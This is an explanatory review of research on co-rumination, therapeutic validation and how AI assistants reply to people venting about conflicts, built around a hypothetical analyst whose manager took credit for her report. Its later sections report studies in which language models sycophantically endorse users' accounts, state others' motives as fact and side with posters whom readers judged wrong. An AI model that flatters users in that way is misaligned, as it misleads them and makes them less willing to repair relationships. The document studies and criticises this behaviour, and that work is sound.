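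Other differences between people could also produce the link. An anxious temperament or an unhappy home might lead someone both to co-ruminate and to become depressed. Researchers can rule out such stable causes by comparing people with themselves at other times. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (2021) did this with 1,504 adolescents surveyed seven times over four years. When adolescents co-ruminated more than usual, they were on average more anxious, more depressed and closer to their friends.

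*More benefits than costs* (2025) reports a similar comparison of 510 Dutch adolescents, surveyed in four waves, with a different result. Adolescents who generally co-ruminated more were more depressed and had better friendships. But when an adolescent co-ruminated more than usual, their friendship was better and the study found no link with depression. Co-rumination didn't predict later changes in depression or friendship quality. These results don't fully support the paper's title, because the study was about a third the size of the other one and failing to find a link with depression doesn't prove that co-rumination is harmless.

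Neither study can rule out causes that change over time. If the manager takes credit for a second report in June, the analyst will probably feel worse and talk to her colleague more that month, even if talking doesn't affect her mood. The same problem affects *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*. After adjustment for earlier distress, adolescents who co-ruminated more were more depressed, anxious and stressed (standardised coefficients of 0.17 to 0.19), while those who felt supported by their best friend were less so. But the researchers measured co-rumination, support and final distress at the same time, so a bad month could still have affected all three.

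The effects of co-rumination also vary a lot around these averages. In the four-year American-led study of 1,504 adolescents, some experienced only the harms and others only the benefits. Those whose symptoms rose most when they co-ruminated gained less closeness than others, so "trade-off" may be a misleading word for what happens to individuals.

Co-rumination may even help some people. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, followed 526 adolescents and asked about co-rumination with online friends. Social anxiety usually predicted later depression, but the more socially anxious adolescents who co-ruminated online were partly protected. People who find it hard to talk to anyone may be better off having a gloomy conversation than having none.

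Solitary rumination also makes it harder to tell whether co-rumination causes distress. Rose found that co-rumination's overlap with rumination explained its link with distress, which may mean that ruminating does the damage and talking is harmless. But Tudder and colleagues cite a study of adolescents' daily lives in which co-rumination led to more rumination later. If lunch with her colleague makes the analyst ruminate at two in the morning, then adjusting for solitary rumination removes the harm that researchers are looking for. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a questionnaire that people fill in only once.

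Nearly all these studies also rely on people's own reports. Malamut and Andrews warn that adolescents who are already depressed or anxious may report more co-rumination than takes place. Friends don't always agree even about whether they discuss problems. When one pupil in the Finnish study named another as someone they talked to, the other named them back only 63% of the time. *Decomposing variance in co-rumination using dyadic daily diary data* found that partners in adult couples agreed so little about day-to-day changes in co-rumination that researchers couldn't measure those changes reliably for the couple as a whole.

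Finally, most participants have been schoolchildren or students, and several studies included only girls or women. Dong and colleagues found a weaker link between co-rumination and depression among adolescents than among undergraduates and adults. So there is no good reason to think the analyst is safe because she is older, though few studies have tested people in her position.

There is fairly good evidence that co-rumination makes a conversation more upsetting. The evidence that it makes people depressed over months is weaker, and any such effect is probably small for most people.

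### When both friends dwell, and when only one does

A questionnaire gives one score to a friendship or to one person's view of it, so it can't show which friend is dwelling on the problem. In *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate*, DiGiovanni, Peters and colleagues (2025) had 85 pairs of close friends, mostly white women at college, discuss a problem for eight minutes. Each friend then watched a recording and rated their own rumination in each 30-second stretch.

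The team plotted the ratings on a grid, with one friend's level along the side and the other's along the bottom, so that each conversation traced a path. A path that stays in the corner where both levels are high indicates mutual rumination, while one that stays where only the person with the problem scores high indicates one-sided rumination. According to Simply Psychology's *Why Venting Together Works*, the friends' levels matched only about a quarter of the time.

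Pairs who spent more time stuck in mutual rumination found each other more responsive and thought the problem was closer to being solved. The friends with the problem also felt better supported. When only the friend with the problem was stuck ruminating, she still thought it was closer to being solved, but the other benefits were missing. Simply Psychology reports that mutual rumination wasn't associated with a worse mood straight afterwards.

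That seems to contradict the experiment by Tudder and colleagues, in which co-rumination made conversations more upsetting, but nobody told these 85 pairs how to talk. Friends who already trust each other may be more willing to go over a problem together and more likely to rate each other as supportive. Being told to dwell on negative feelings may also be more unpleasant than doing so unprompted.

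Simply Psychology goes much too far in suggesting that co-rumination might be the solution. A few minutes after talking about the problem, the friends felt it was closer to being solved, but nobody checked whether it was. Zech and Rimé's volunteers also felt helped, but they didn't recover any faster. The study is better evidence that what the listener does affects how supportive the conversation feels.

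*Reconceptualizing co-rumination* (2026), a theoretical article in *Psychological Review*, argues that research has concentrated too much on the trade-off, mostly in adolescent friendships. It recommends studying both people's part in the conversation, its topic, what they want from it, and their relationship. The analyst and her colleague might be looking for sympathy or trying to decide whether to complain. They might be discussing one man's behaviour or a round of redundancies that threatens the whole office. All these conversations could get the same score on the old questionnaire.

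Co-rumination about a shared problem may sometimes lead to action. In *Beyond the Trade-Off*, DiGiovanni (2025) followed people around the 2024 US presidential election, including through 28 days of daily diaries. On days and in weeks when people co-ruminated about social and political issues more than usual, they also took more political action. The talking may have prompted the action, or a dramatic news story may have prompted both. Still, the finding is a useful exception to the assumption that people who go over a problem together do nothing about it. The new theory doesn't yet predict which conversations will help and which will harm, so for now it is mostly useful for deciding what to measure.

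### Four conditions to check

Rose defines co-rumination as conversation that is repetitive, mutual and focused on the negative. Her questionnaire doesn't measure lack of resolution separately, but it matters for the effect on mood. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* summarises research in which co-rumination made people feel worse, particularly when they didn't try to move on to distraction or problem solving.

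| Condition | Question to ask | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Do they return to the problem when both already know the details? | The third lunch about the same meeting, with no news | They return to it because the manager has replied |
| Mutuality | Do both people keep the discussion going? | The colleague asks for more and adds her own grievance | The colleague listens, then changes the subject |
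| Negative focus | Do they spend most of the time on how bad it feels or could get? | "I'd be sick. And he'll do it again." | They are angry, but also talk about who noticed her work |
| Lack of resolution | Do they finish without a decision, a new understanding or a change of subject? | They stop only because lunch is over | They draft an email, or agree to leave it until Friday |

Speculation about causes doesn't need its own row, because a fifth theory about the manager's character already counts as repetition.

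A conversation counts as co-rumination in Rose's sense only if it meets the first three conditions. The fourth identifies the kind most likely to leave people feeling worse. Nobody has tested all the combinations separately or identified a number of repetitions at which talking becomes harmful, but there is evidence for some of the distinctions. In Malamut and Andrews's study, pupils who discussed problems with more classmates had slightly fewer symptoms (a standardised coefficient of −0.12), while those who co-ruminated more with the classmates they talked to had more symptoms (0.22). So a conversation isn't necessarily co-rumination just because it is about a problem, or because the analyst has already told three other people.

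Mutuality is the easiest condition to misjudge because a friend can keep a discussion going without saying much. When the colleague asks "And then what did he say?", it prompts the analyst to replay the meeting just as effectively as if the colleague had shared a grievance of their own. If the colleague only nods while the analyst keeps going over the same problem, they aren't co-ruminating, but the analyst is still ruminating aloud.

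## Validating a feeling and endorsing an account: what assistants do

Over lunch, the colleague could easily slip from validating the analyst's anger ("No wonder you're furious") to endorsing her account of the manager ("He planned it"). Therapists have tried to separate the two, because they think validation matters in treatment but know that a distressed person's account can be wrong.

### Validation in therapy

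The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation a central part of dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for people with borderline personality disorder, who have great difficulty controlling intense emotions. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises her view that validating someone means communicating that their response makes sense in their circumstances, while invalidating them means telling them they are wrong about their own experience. DBT therapists also press their clients to change. In theory, validation makes an emotion less intense, so the client can better learn to manage it.

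*Evaluating the Effect of Interpersonal Responding on Emotional Sensitivity and Reactivity* (Erikson, 2011) describes a cycle in which distress can grow when it isn't validated. A very upset person often expresses the feeling inaccurately, as the analyst would if she told a friend, "Everyone in that building despises me." The friend hears the exaggeration and says she is overreacting. That upsets her more, and if it keeps happening, she reacts faster and more strongly the next time, which makes her friends more dismissive.

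Erikson counts warm, well-meant support for harmful behaviour as invalidation, and says that withdrawing such support can be validating. A friend who cheered the analyst on as she emailed the whole company to call her manager a thief would be kind, but wouldn't be validating her in Erikson's sense.

DBT also teaches a skill called "Check the facts". *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* explains that it helps patients separate their thoughts and emotions from what happened. Its example is a patient who reasons, "If I am angry, he must have done something wrong". The patient's anger is real either way, but it isn't evidence that the other person did something wrong.

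Linehan uses "validation" for more than feelings. *Levels of Validation* starts with paying attention and then reflecting back what the person said without judging it, neither of which requires an opinion of the manager. A higher level, acknowledging what really is valid, might require one. So a DBT therapist who talks about validating a client may mean something that includes agreeing with her where the facts are clear.

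### Does validation calm people?

In 2011, Shenk and Fruzzetti gave 70 students stressful mental arithmetic and then either validating or invalidating comments about how they felt. Students who got the invalidating comments ended up worse off. Later summaries disagree about whether the validating comments calmed students. Erikson, whose supervisor was Fruzzetti, reports that they reduced arousal, according to both physical measures and the students' own ratings. According to Kuo and colleagues, the validated students' heart rates fell, but their negative feelings didn't change significantly, and their skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, went up.

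Comparing a kind listener with an unkind one can't show whether the kindness helped or the unkindness hurt, so Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues added a third group in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*. They gave 90 healthy young adults three rounds of arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each round, some told the experimenter how they felt and heard replies such as "lots of people have said that they felt that way". Others heard replies such as "you shouldn't be as stressed/frustrated as this". The rest described their feelings on an online form and got no reply.

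The invalidating replies did harm. Over the three rounds, the heart rates of people who got them rose relative to both other groups. They also felt less safe, averaging 3.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.83 for people given validating replies and 3.77 for people given none. Eight of the ten people who said they wouldn't take part again had received invalidating replies.

The validating replies, by contrast, did no better than silence on any measure. Skin conductance was higher with validation than with no reply, though talking to anyone may raise it. Greville-Harris and colleagues had about 30 people in each group, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They also excluded anyone with a history of mental illness or more than mild anxiety or depression, who might benefit more from validation.

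Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) reports three experiments, with 307 students in total, that come much closer to testing real grievances than experiments using arithmetic do. The students wrote for five minutes about a time when they had felt intense anger, then described it to a researcher. Some had caught a partner cheating, and others had been fighting with roommates or parents. The researcher replied with comments like either "Of course you'd be angry about that" or "Why would that make you so angry?"

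Both groups' positive feelings fell while they were writing, then recovered only in the students who heard validating replies. The groups' negative feelings did not differ significantly. If the analyst is like these students, an assistant that validates her anger may leave her more hopeful or curious than one that questions it, though about equally upset.

Kuo and colleagues ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of commenting only on the feeling. They had 126 students imagine one of two painful scenes, such as their mother rejecting them over low exam marks, and rate 12 emotions. A computer then told each student that either 90% or 10% of others had reported the same strongest emotion. Every student did this twice, once with each kind of feedback.

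Oddly, students' ratings of how they felt rose more after the invalidating message than after the validating one. On a dial from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), they rose from 4.34 to 5.46 after the invalidating message, but only from 4.07 to 4.21 after the validating message, which was not a significant change. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the invalidating message may have surprised or interested students, or come as a relief after the scene. Students may also have been reassured to learn that hardly anyone else felt as bad. Either way, getting ten seconds of statistics from a computer isn't much like being understood by someone.

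Validation might also work differently for anger. Kuo and colleagues predicted that it would calm fear, sadness and shame but make anger worse, because angry people already tend to be sure they are right. They couldn't test this properly, since anger or disgust was the strongest emotion for only eight students in the validation condition. Among students who generally struggled to manage their emotions, validation improved mood more when the main feeling was shame or sadness, and less when it was fear. The analyst is angry but also ashamed of having sat there, so a validating reply might soothe one feeling and do little for the other.

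### Comforting messages

Communication researchers study a similar idea called person-centredness, or how much a comforting message acknowledges and elaborates on the upset person's feelings. *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings* (Reynolds, 2020) describes an experiment by Xi Tian and colleagues with 325 married adults. Each participant imagined describing a recent marital argument to someone they knew, then read one of six possible replies.

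The least person-centred replies told people that nobody was worth getting so worked up about. People found these replies domineering and poorly argued, and felt angry. The most person-centred replies told people, "you have every right to feel upset". People felt less pressured by these and expected their feelings to improve more. But the conversations were imaginary, and expecting to feel better is weak evidence of actual relief, let alone recovery.

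The unpopular replies also included some crude reframing, pointing out that an argument isn't the worst thing that could happen. People may have disliked the new perspective, the dismissal, or both. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how the analyst would react if an assistant offered her another view without telling her to calm down.

### What the supportive replies agreed with

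Very few of these experiments separate validation from endorsement. The supportive replies often endorse part of the person's story as well as validating the feeling. An especially clear example is in *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, where the "validation-based" therapist tells a client who feels unseen that their reactions seem "neither exaggerated nor arbitrary". The therapist can't know whether the reactions are exaggerated without knowing what other people did.

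| Source | Supportive wording | What it accepts besides the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | 90% of others felt the same | Nothing |
| Greville-Harris and colleagues | Lots of people felt that way | Very little, since nobody had wronged anyone |
| Ohio State University | "Of course you'd be angry about that" | That the event happened roughly as described |
| Reynolds | "you have every right to feel upset" | Perhaps that the spouse gave good cause |
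| *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* | "neither exaggerated nor arbitrary" | That the reaction was in proportion to events |

Validation helped people least in the two experiments where its wording stayed closest to the feeling. People may like validation partly because someone is taking their side. But those experiments also used arithmetic and imaginary scenes, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of these studies tested a reply that validated the person's feeling while openly declining to judge their account, which is how an assistant would need to reply to be both warm and neutral.

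### Nine behaviours in one reply

Chi and colleagues measured the difference in an assistant's replies. With a clinical psychologist, they defined nine things a reply might do. They found that these tended to occur together in three groups, which they named Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The example replies to the analyst are invented.

| Group | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validates the emotion | "I can see why you're so angry." |
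| Soothe | Affirms the person's worth | "Sticking with one report for four months takes commitment." |
| Soothe | Calms and steadies | "You don't have to settle any of this tonight." |
| Reframe | Offers another interpretation | "Might the directors already know who wrote it?" |
| Reframe | Explains how people react | "Many people freeze when something catches them off guard." |
| Reframe | Contradicts a judgment of blame | "You did nothing wrong by staying quiet." |
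| Endorse | States motives or outcomes as fact | "He did it to get promoted." |
| Endorse | Agrees about who was wrong | "Taking credit for your work was unfair." |
| Endorse | Raises the emotional intensity | "This is a disgusting betrayal." |

Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, judged the replies. For each behaviour, the judge first marked whether it was present in the reply and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. Both judges successfully scored 8,930 of GPT-5.6 Luna's roughly 9,000 replies to the 2,991 Reddit posts.

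Each Soothe behaviour appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, and each Reframe behaviour in 68% to 85%. Each Endorse behaviour appeared in 19% to 40%, so at least 40% of replies contained some endorsement. These figures pool the replies that the model gave as a friend, as a therapist and with no instructions.

The model appeared to question people more often than it agreed with them. But a reply can count towards Reframe without questioning anything the analyst said about her manager. For example, telling her that she did nothing wrong counts because it contradicts her self-blame, though she would probably hear it as comfort. Explaining that people freeze under pressure counts too. The figures for Soothe are also generous, because a reply only has to mention the person's feelings to count as emotional validation. The scoring guide's example of the weakest emotional validation is a reply that tells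 someone they're probably overreacting.

Endorsement was almost unrelated to soothing and only slightly less common in replies that also reframed (r = −0.10). A single reply can easily soothe, endorse and reframe: "Anyone would be upset. He obviously wanted the credit. Still, the directors may remember your earlier drafts." The second sentence attributes a motive to the analyst that nobody has established, and the kind, sensible sentences around it make that claim easy to accept.

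This near independence also suggests that a developer could make an assistant agree less without making it colder. The therapist prompt is better evidence, since it made replies warmer and also made them endorse the user's account slightly less.

### Friends, therapists and venting

Each role prompt was two short sentences. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each prompt moved the average reply from the one the model gave without instructions.

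| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

By the usual rule of thumb, these differences are small, except the two for soothing, which are small to medium. The gap in endorsement between friend and therapist widened to 0.43 when Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length. It was also 0.19 standard deviations larger for venting posts than for advice-seeking ones. A user who asks an assistant to talk to her like a friend and then complains about her boss combines the two conditions that most increased agreement in this study.

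Very little of the extra agreement sounded heated. In the friend role, assistants stated motives or outcomes as fact 13 percentage points more often than in the therapist role, and agreed about blame 7 points more often. Only 18.6% of all replies raised the emotional intensity, for example with "That's outrageous!", and there was no reliable difference between the roles. The friend was more likely to remark calmly that the manager had wanted the directors to think the work was his. Lay readers often missed this kind of endorsement.

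The agreement could do harm even in a calm tone. Parlamis and colleagues found that people who vented to a third party ended up angrier, and that blame accounted for part of the difference. A calm sentence about the manager's motives could add as much to the analyst's blame as an outburst would, and might persuade her more because it sounds considered. However, Parlamis's later experiment found no significant effect on anger when a third party blamed the offender, so the idea that calm endorsement makes people angrier still needs testing.

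Venting drew more endorsement than advice-seeking even without a role prompt to encourage it. The overall difference of 0.31 standard deviations fell to 0.23 after Chi and colleagues adjusted for the posts' length, topic, negative emotion and interpersonal conflict. Venting posts also drew more soothing, by 0.58 standard deviations. Venting may draw more endorsement simply because it gives the model more to agree with. The model can agree or disagree with "He's a thief," but would usually answer "Should I say something to him?" with advice. The two kinds of post mostly came from different people, so other differences between them could also have affected the replies.

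### How far to trust these figures

Endorsement is hard to judge, even for people with training. Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained raters score the same 60 replies and measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe, but only 0.40 for Endorse. The confidence interval for Endorse ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true agreement could be barely better than chance or fairly good.

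The two language models' ratings agreed with each other much better on Endorse (0.75), and each model's ratings agreed reasonably well with the average of the two human raters (0.63 and 0.65). This shows that the models applied the definitions consistently, but not necessarily correctly, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The concept itself may be partly responsible for the difficulty. "It really does look like he left you out" could be sympathy, a reading of the evidence or a verdict on the manager, so careful readers might reasonably disagree about it.

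Chi and colleagues scored only the first reply to each post, and the people who wrote the posts never saw the replies, so the study did not measure how the replies made anyone feel. The posts came from four Reddit communities, where workplace problems were more typical of advice-seeking than of venting. The analyst's message therefore resembles an advice-seeking post in subject, though its style is like that of a venting post.

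OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5.6, and an earlier comparison in the same paper shows how much the size of these effects can change. With the older GPT-5.3 and differently worded prompts, the friend role raised endorsement by 0.73 on an earlier version of the scale, compared with 0.52 for GPT-5.6. The therapist role lowered it by 0.42 with the older model and 0.16 with the newer one. Because Chi and colleagues changed the model and the prompts together, they couldn't tell which caused the difference. The direction of each effect was the same both times, so it is safer to expect a new model to show the same direction than the same size.

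### Do assistants agree more than people do?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares replies from several leading models with human replies, which Chi and colleagues did not have. On general requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than humans did. The Stanford figure of 49% that The Next Web reported probably comes from the same line of research, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

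The human responses came from professional advice columnists and the most popular Reddit comments. Both are probably blunter than the analyst's friends would be with her, since the writers have no friendship to protect. The comparison shows that models agree more than strangers who write advice for an audience do, but they might not agree more than a loyal friend would.

The researchers also used posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Models endorsed the poster's behaviour too often, even when users had voted against the poster. On a separate set of statements about problematic actions, models endorsed the actions 47% of the time on average. This is a plain rate, unlike the earlier 47%, which compared models with people.

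All these results concern users' own actions. The analyst hasn't done anything yet, and she wants agreement about somebody else. An assistant that approves of its users too readily may well accept their accounts of other people too, but researchers need to measure that separately.

A definition of sycophancy can cover more than endorsement, so two assistants could get the same overall score when only one of them takes sides. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's "face", or self-image, and compares models with humans on five behaviours. One is telling users they weren't in the wrong when human readers said they were, which is endorsement. Another is using indirect language, such as suggestions instead of commands. "You could perhaps ask him to add your name" would count as indirect, though it doesn't endorse anything the analyst said about her manager.

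Assistants can also agree with a user who thinks the person telling the story is wrong. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example from the same Reddit forum, about someone who doesn't tip when picking up food. When the researchers asked the model Qwen3.6-27B neutrally whether the writer was in the wrong, it answered no in 14 of 15 attempts. When they added "I think the author is in the wrong", it answered yes in 4 of 5.

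This was an illustration, not a measure of how often it happens, but it suggests a risk that the word "flattery" doesn't cover. If the analyst wrote that the whole thing was her own fault for just sitting there, an assistant that defers to stated opinions might agree with that too. Chi and colleagues count such agreement with self-blame as endorsement. An agreeable assistant may leave someone who is ashamed worse off than someone who is angry, because it helps her condemn herself.

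The measurements above all concern replies to a single message, but the analyst might send ten. If each reply independently had a one-in-five chance of containing some endorsement, the chance that at least one of ten would contain it is about 89%. Replies in a real conversation aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier answers before writing the next one. By its fourth reply, it could be treating a claim it made about the manager's motives in the first as fact. Or it might take up something the analyst mentions in the manager's favour. We can't tell from the rate for first replies which is more common.

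### When agreement is the right reply

Endorsing a person's account is sometimes right. Suppose a woman writes that her partner hit her last night and that she keeps wondering whether she provoked him. If an assistant replies only "I can hear how distressed you are," it avoids taking sides but leaves out what she most needs to hear, that he was wrong to hit her. Telling her so would, in Linehan's terms, acknowledge what is valid. Erikson counts unresponsiveness as a form of invalidation, so a neutral answer could do harm.

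Chi and colleagues accept this, and say that agreeing about blame can support someone who has been treated unfairly. They told their judges to record what a reply did, not whether it was the right thing to say, so the 19% to 40% is not an error rate. Some of those replies presumably agreed with people who were right, and some of the replies that endorsed nothing may have failed people who had described clear mistreatment.

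They suggest judging a reply by whether it treats an uncertain interpretation as settled, goes further than the user did, or leaves room for other explanations. The analyst was in the room when the manager presented her report as his own, so she is a good witness to that. An assistant could say this was unfair if he gave her no credit, and it would be agreeing with very little that she doesn't know. If it agreed that "he did it to get promoted," it would be endorsing a claim about motives that she can't see and that it knows even less about. "People like that don't stop" goes further still, because it is a prediction about his character based on one meeting.

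In both cases the assistant has heard only one side, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. If it tells the woman that hitting her was wrong, it has said something true about hitting people even if her account is incomplete. If it withholds that and her account is accurate, she may go on blaming herself and stay in danger. The analyst, however, loses little if the assistant admits that it can't know why her manager did it. If it endorses a guess about his motives, she may have to work with him for years on the basis of that guess.

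## What happens to people who vent to an assistant

Unlike Chi and colleagues, other researchers have had people talk to an assistant themselves and then report how they felt or what they intended to do. They found that venting to an assistant brings relief, at least for a few minutes. They also found that people feel surer they were right in a conflict, and less willing to repair it, when the assistant agrees with them than when it disagrees. Nobody seems to have tested whether going over the same problems with an assistant for months makes people more depressed or anxious. It is plausible, but an assistant differs from a friend in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger.

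### Relief after one conversation

Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, had 150 people vent twice, a week apart, once to a chatbot and once in a journal. Some started with the chatbot and others with the journal. According to SMU (Singapore Management University), participants recalled a frustrating experience with another person, then either discussed it for ten minutes with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, or typed their thoughts into a Word document.

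People were less angry, frustrated and afraid after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal. The chatbot made no significant difference to sadness, stress or loneliness, or to how much social support people felt they had. PsyPost, a psychology news site, suggests that sadness may not have changed because people tended to recall intense experiences.

People expressed their anger in both sessions, so expressing it can't explain why they felt calmer after one than after the other. The replies probably made the difference. But Hu and colleagues didn't compare different kinds of reply, so My AI might have calmed people by sympathising, by offering another view, or just by interrupting them every few lines. Because no group simply waited for ten minutes, the experiment also can't show whether the chatbot calmed people or the journal kept them angry. The team measured feelings straight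 after each session, so the results don't show whether the relief lasted. Hu told PsyPost that the benefit was "temporary emotional relief".

In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether people have to believe that a human is answering for venting to help. They had 279 people vent either to what they knew was a chatbot or to what they thought was a person. A chatbot wrote the replies for both groups, and the researchers lightly edited the supposedly human ones to make them more convincing. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived social support rose by similar amounts in both groups.

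Everyone in this experiment vented, so some of them might have felt better after any short break. This may also be why loneliness fell here but not in the first experiment, which compared a chatbot with a journal.

### Reframing with and without validation

The experiment closest to the analyst's situation is in Li and Shih's *Managing Anger*. They had 1,208 employed Americans describe a recent event at work that had made them angry, then discuss it for at least five rounds with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They told about half the participants that they were talking to an AI, and the rest that they were talking to Emily Carter, an expert in emotion regulation for whom the researchers had invented a LinkedIn profile.

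The chatbot reframed the event for everyone. One example in its instructions was that a colleague who makes someone angry might be dealing with personal issues. For half the groups, it also validated the person's feelings in every reply. People rated their anger about the event from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation, then rated how well the conversation had helped them manage that anger.

| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a human |
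|---|---|---|
| Fall in anger, reframing only | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Fall in anger, reframing and validation | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Rated success, reframing only (1–7) | 3.44 | 4.03 |
| Rated success, reframing and validation (1–7) | 3.82 | 4.30 |

Anger fell by about a quarter of a point more with validation than without it, whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. The effect was small (d is about 0.18 among those who knew it was an AI), and the confidence interval for that group, from 0.02 to 0.49 points, only just excludes zero. Believing that the expert was human made a slightly larger difference, about 0.3 points.

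These results suggest that an assistant can validate feelings without spoiling the effect of reframing. They don't show that validation would calm anyone by itself, because no group got validation without reframing. Li and Shih also used a broad version of validation, telling the chatbot to say it shared the person's feelings ("Seeing you so disappointed is really bringing me down too") and to add exclamation marks. Any of this could have helped. A developer might reasonably not want an assistant to claim feelings it may not have.

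Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 across all the groups in Li and Shih's experiment, but some of it might have faded anyway. Participants waited 30 to 50 seconds for each reply, and Peuters and colleagues found that anger can fade within 30 seconds of distraction. Every participant had a conversation, so there is no way to tell how much anger would have faded without one. The drop therefore doesn't disprove Parlamis's finding that reframing by a third party didn't significantly change anger.

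Li and Shih found that people benefited more if they thought they were talking to a human, while Hu and colleagues found no difference. These results may not conflict, because an experiment with 279 people would miss an effect as small as Li and Shih's about half the time. Li and Shih also excluded 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human. If those people had found the replies less helpful, leaving them out would have made the supposed human seem more helpful.

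### Wanting to talk to an AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text conversation. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6. After exclusions, 944 people had shared an experience, which could be a happy one.

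People who had chosen an AI and got one felt more empathy from their partner, and enjoyed the conversation more, than people who talked to a stranger. People who had wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a stranger, but did not rate empathy or enjoyment significantly higher. The researchers also used a language model to score the AI's replies, which rated as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI. So the difference seems to have come from what people wanted or expected.

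The analyst opened the assistant herself, so she is more like the satisfied group. Someone who writes to an assistant at midnight because her sister isn't answering the phone might get less out of the same replies. But the human listeners in these experiments were other participants, who may have been worse at listening than a sister would be.

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports on five studies that compared supportive messages from language models with messages from people. The models' messages were as effective as the human ones, and sometimes more effective. Both kinds worked better when they included specific advice that people could act on.

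### Agreement about a conflict

A conversation can make someone feel better and still leave them with a less accurate view of what happened. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and five colleagues, published in final form in *Science* in March 2026, examined how agreement affects people's judgement. The 11 models it tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to mean percentage points. On general requests for advice, for example, humans endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time and the models were 48 points higher, or about 87%. When Reddit users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

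Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had voted against them, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the vote. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own over eight rounds with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving model agreed with people about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

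The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after agreement than after disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
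| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing some of one's own behaviour. People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had got agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had got disapproval. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about those. But a one-point change on a seven-point scale is still large for a single conversation.

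The researchers had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Being told off by a machine might have made some people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval. If that is generally true, an assistant that only validates the analyst's anger might lead her to think it agrees with her about the manager.

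In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the second, it made no difference whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human, although they trusted it more when they thought a human wrote it. So an assistant wouldn't do less harm just by sounding colder or reminding people that it is a machine. Developers would have to change what it agrees with. Chi and colleagues' results suggest they could do this while keeping the warmth.

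People preferred the replies that made them surer of themselves. They also trusted the agreeing model about 6% to 9% more, and often called it "objective" or "fair". Agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect on people's judgement.

The analyst's case is different because she is complaining about somebody else's behaviour, not her own. If her manager did take credit for her work, she has nothing to apologise for, and an assistant that made her less willing to apologise would do her no harm. But if he had credited her in a covering note, she might need to admit that she had misjudged him, and an assistant that had agreed he took the credit could make that harder. Cheng and colleagues didn't report how upset people were after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the replies that distort judgement most also bring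 the most relief.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) followed 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to be as supportive as an ideal friend.

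Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. But Metko reported in the newsletter BrainPost that negative mood fell in both the chatbot and human groups, compared with the journal group. In the week after the trial, students were more than twice as likely to keep writing to their human partner as to Sam.

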